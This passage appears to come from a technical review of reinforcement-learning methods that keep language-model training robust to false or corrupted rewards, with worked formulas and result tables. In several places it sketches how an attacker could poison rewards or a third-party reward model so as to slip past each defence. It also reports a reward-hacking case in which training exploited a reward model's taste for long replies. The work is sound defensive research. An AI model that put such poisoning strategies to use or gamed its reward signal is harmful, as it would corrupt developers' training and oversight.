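Taking the minimum of the heads' predictions makes training steadier because it discards falsely high predictions and varies less than a single prediction. If three heads make independent, normally distributed errors with a variance of 1, their minimum has a variance of 0.56, but it is also 0.85 too low on average. All the heads then learn from this lowered target, which lowers the next minimum further. In the experiment, the predictions clustered in a narrow band at the low end. The heads no longer predicted high values for very good answers,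 so the actor lacked the information it needed to prefer them. The same feedback drove values down when offline learners used a minimum on corrupted Hopper data.

Predictions that fall in a narrow range can look confident. The version that used the minimum had a stable training loss and rising rewards, but in the dialogue task it wrote long, incoherent replies and often broke the required format, so Zhu and colleagues left it out of the results. The next table shows average accuracy on the same seven maths and science tests after training on majority-vote labels from one subject.

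| Training subject | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Minimum over heads | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 | 37.3 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 39.6 |
| Maths | 34.6 | 34.7 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 39.7 |

DVPO, their own method, predicts a range of possible rewards for each token instead of a single value. It has three heads, each of which outputs 200 quantiles, or points that mark out the distribution from worst to best. The critic averages the heads, applies GAE to every quantile and gives the actor the mean. Its loss has eight parts, and the most distinctive one treats the two ends of the distribution differently:

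max(0, predicted lower spread − target lower spread) + max(0, target upper spread − predicted upper spread).

The first term penalises a lower end that is wider than the target's, which limits the effect of falsely low rewards. The second penalises an upper end that is too narrow, which preserves the chance of a very good answer. Another part of the loss applies only when the predicted mean is below the target mean.

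DVPO had the best averages, but more than half of its lead over PPO after maths training came from AIME, where it scored 56.7% and PPO 36.7%. DVPO was also sensitive to tuning. Changing one risk setting from 0.1 to 0.05 or 0.2 lowered its average after science training from 39.6% to 37.0% or 37.4%, about the same as PPO's.

In the dialogue task, DVPO averaged 86.8%, compared with 86.3% before training, 85.2% for PPO and 28.8% for GRPO. PPO did far better here than at the end of the VRPO experiment, probably because Zhu and colleagues limited the number of training steps. The test therefore doesn't show whether DVPO would still perform well after more training. Zhu and colleagues warn that extreme reward corruption can degrade DVPO. Neither the VRPO nor the DVPO experiments include a run with correct rewards, so we can't calculate a recovered share for either method.

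DVPO's loss limits the effect of falsely low rewards but preserves high ones by design, so an attacker would probably do better to raise the rewards for bad answers than to lower those for good ones. Nobody appears to have tried this attack.

### Repairing the policy update

An error in an advantage estimate does the most harm when it reverses the estimate's sign. Several methods change how the actor uses advantages that may be wrong, without changing the critic.

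**A symmetric loss.** Byun and Perrault borrow a technique for training image classifiers when some labels are false. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the label. It grows without limit as p approaches 0, so a confident network makes a large correction when it meets a false label. Reversing the roles of label and prediction, and replacing log 0 with −1, gives 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. The symmetric loss combines the two. For an action a with a positive advantage A, the A2C version is

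αA × (−log π(a)) + βA × (1 − π(a)),

where α and β are weights. The PPO version uses PPO's clipped objective for the first part and divides the second by the action's old probability. The added part pushes hardest when π(a) is 0.5, so it helps an undecided agent commit to an action.

Byun and Perrault changed 10% of the rewards in 22 Atari games from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Symmetric PPO beat PPO in 19 of the games with these false rewards and in 16 without them. The table lists the eight games in their main results, along with recovered shares calculated from the scores.

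| Game | PPO, true rewards | PPO, 10% false | Symmetric PPO, 10% false | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,128 | 525 | 713 | 0.31 |
| Gravitar | 371 | 269 | 332 | 0.62 |
| NameThisGame | 5,665 | 2,681 | 5,187 | 0.84 |
| UpNDown | 58,289 | 8,815 | 73,490 | 1.31 |
| CrazyClimber | 86,764 | 71,144 | 99,810 | 1.84 |
| MsPacman | 837 | 704 | 1,011 | 2.31 |
| Centipede | 2,961 | 4,759 | 7,525 | n/a |
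| Frostbite | 268 | 509 | 23 | n/a |

In the three games with shares above 1, symmetric PPO also learned better than PPO with true rewards. The results are averages of only five runs, and some vary widely. In Centipede and Frostbite, PPO scored higher with the false rewards. If most steps in these games earn nothing, the changes mainly add false points, which act as a bonus for staying alive. Symmetric PPO nearly failed in Frostbite, which is a reason for caution.

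The method also improved a language model's summaries of online posts. GPT-4 Turbo preferred these summaries to the reference text 52.5% of the time, compared with 43.3% for PPO. But both parts of the loss use the same advantage, so if false rewards have reversed its sign, the added part pushes the actor further in the wrong direction. The method therefore relies on most advantages for an action having the right sign.

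**Weighting by how easily the sign flips.** Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how much a reward model would have to change before an answer's advantage changed sign. The learner samples several answers to each question and uses each answer's reward minus the group average as its advantage, Aⱼ. The reward model turns each answer into a list of internal features, hⱼ, and its last layer converts them into a score. The smallest change to the last layer's weights that can flip the sign is

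Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖,

where h̄ is the group's average features. The learner then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, where ε is the size of error it wants to guard against.

Suppose the features of two answers each lie a distance of 2 from the average, and the answers have advantages of 0.5 and 0.1. Their Δs are then 0.25 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first answer gets a weight of 0.6 and the second a weight of −1. The method doesn't cut off negative weights at zero, so it reverses the least reliable updates. It sets ε separately for each batch so that a chosen fraction of the answers have Δs below it.

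Ono and colleagues tested the method on summarisation and instruction-following, using a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The method had the highest win rate in most settings, compared with alternatives that included an ensemble of reward models. It needs only one reward model and does not need that model's training data.

Of these methods, this one comes closest to accounting for an attacker, because its weight is based on the worst possible change to the last layer. But it treats a large advantage as reliable, all else being equal. If someone has poisoned the preference data so that the reward model gives a bad answer a much higher score than better ones, Δ will be large and the method will treat the error as reliable.

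**Gating surprising failures.** *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) also considers how likely the policy was to choose the action. A rare action produces a large update, so a rare failure can distort a whole batch. The method multiplies each update by a gate between 0 and 1, which in its simplest form is

gate = sigmoid(A × surprise), with surprise = −log π(a).

For an action with a probability of 1%, the surprise is 4.6. The gate is then 0.01 if the advantage is −1, so the failure counts for almost nothing, and 0.99 if the advantage is +1, so the success counts almost fully. For an action with a probability of 90%, the gate stays close to one half in both cases.

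An attacker who makes a rare good action look bad would therefore have little effect in a single update. But the gate gives almost full weight to a false reward that makes a rare bad action look good. It also offers little protection for common actions, because it roughly halves both true and false updates to them.

### Training without a critic

A more drastic fix is to remove the critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The original version also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but a variant called Dr.GRPO omits this step. Without a value model, GRPO avoids the problems of poor initialisation, bootstrapping and corrupted value estimates, and it saves the compute needed to train one.

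Removing a bad critic helps, but repairing it helped more in the VC-PPO experiments. Plain PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, GRPO, which has no critic, scored 35.8%, and PPO with a repaired critic scored 41.9%. Yue and colleagues argue that a good critic can show which steps in an answer mattered, whereas GRPO penalizes a correct step in a wrong answer as much as the mistake. EVPO is a compromise that drops the critic only for batches where the critic's predictions are no better than a constant.

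False rewards still reach the policy, and each one changes the advantages of all the answers because it shifts the group average. Suppose one of four answers is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the group average gives the correct answer an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. If a wrong answer also receives a 1, the correct answer's advantage falls to 0.5 and the wrong answer gets the same. If the correct answer receives a 0 instead, all four advantages are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question. GRPO's collapse in both dialogue experiments shows that false rewards can do serious damage even without a critic.

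Noise-corrected GRPO addresses this problem by estimating how often rewards are wrong. Let ρ₀ be the probability that a wrong answer receives a 1, and ρ₁ the probability that a correct answer receives a 0. The corrected reward is

(observed reward − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁),

which equals the true reward on average. With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, an observed 1 becomes 1.29 and an observed 0 becomes −0.14. Without the correction, the average gap between correct and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but it still has the right sign. If both rates are the same for every question, subtracting the group average cancels ρ₀, and the correction simply makes the updates larger. It can't tell which individual rewards are false.

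### From random noise to a deliberate attack

As with the two corridors, targeted errors can do far more harm than random ones. If 10% of rewards are reversed at random, correct answers still earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the model still learns the right thing, but more slowly. An attacker who can reverse 10% of rewards could instead reverse every reward on a tenth of the questions, such as all those on one subject, and the model would learn to answer that subject wrongly. The overall error rate would still be 10%, and a correction based on it would leave the advantages for that subject with the wrong sign.

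The results with flipped Atari rewards are therefore weak evidence about a deliberate attack. The majority-vote experiments are more informative, because a false label applies to every answer to its question and doesn't average out within a group. The dialogue experiments resemble an attack more closely still, because training exploited the reward model's tendency to overrate long replies. However, a developer can easily measure length, and an attacker could choose an error that is harder to notice. An attacker could also adapt to the defence, and none of the methods in this section appears to have been tested against one who did.

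The VC-PPO repairs probably carry over best, because they tie the critic to observed rewards whatever the reason for its errors. They matter because an inaccurate critic can do lasting damage even without further tampering. In the earlier calculations, a single corruption of stored values faded as learning continued. But in the AIME experiments, the policy stopped producing long reasoning before the critic could recover, and plain PPO never restored it.

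An attacker could exploit this without breaking into the developer's system. Ono and colleagues note that developers often use third-party reward models without access to the data behind them. If a developer starts the critic as a copy of such a model, the model's publisher determines the critic's first predictions. Value pretraining would probably remove errors planted in those predictions if the rewards during pretraining are genuine, but nobody seems to have tested this.

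If the same third-party model also supplies the rewards, pretraining would teach the critic to predict the false scores accurately. Setting λ to 1 would include each false score in full in the target for every token of the answer. The developer would need a separate check on the rewards. Robust reward estimation wouldn't provide one, because it assumes that most rewards are genuine.
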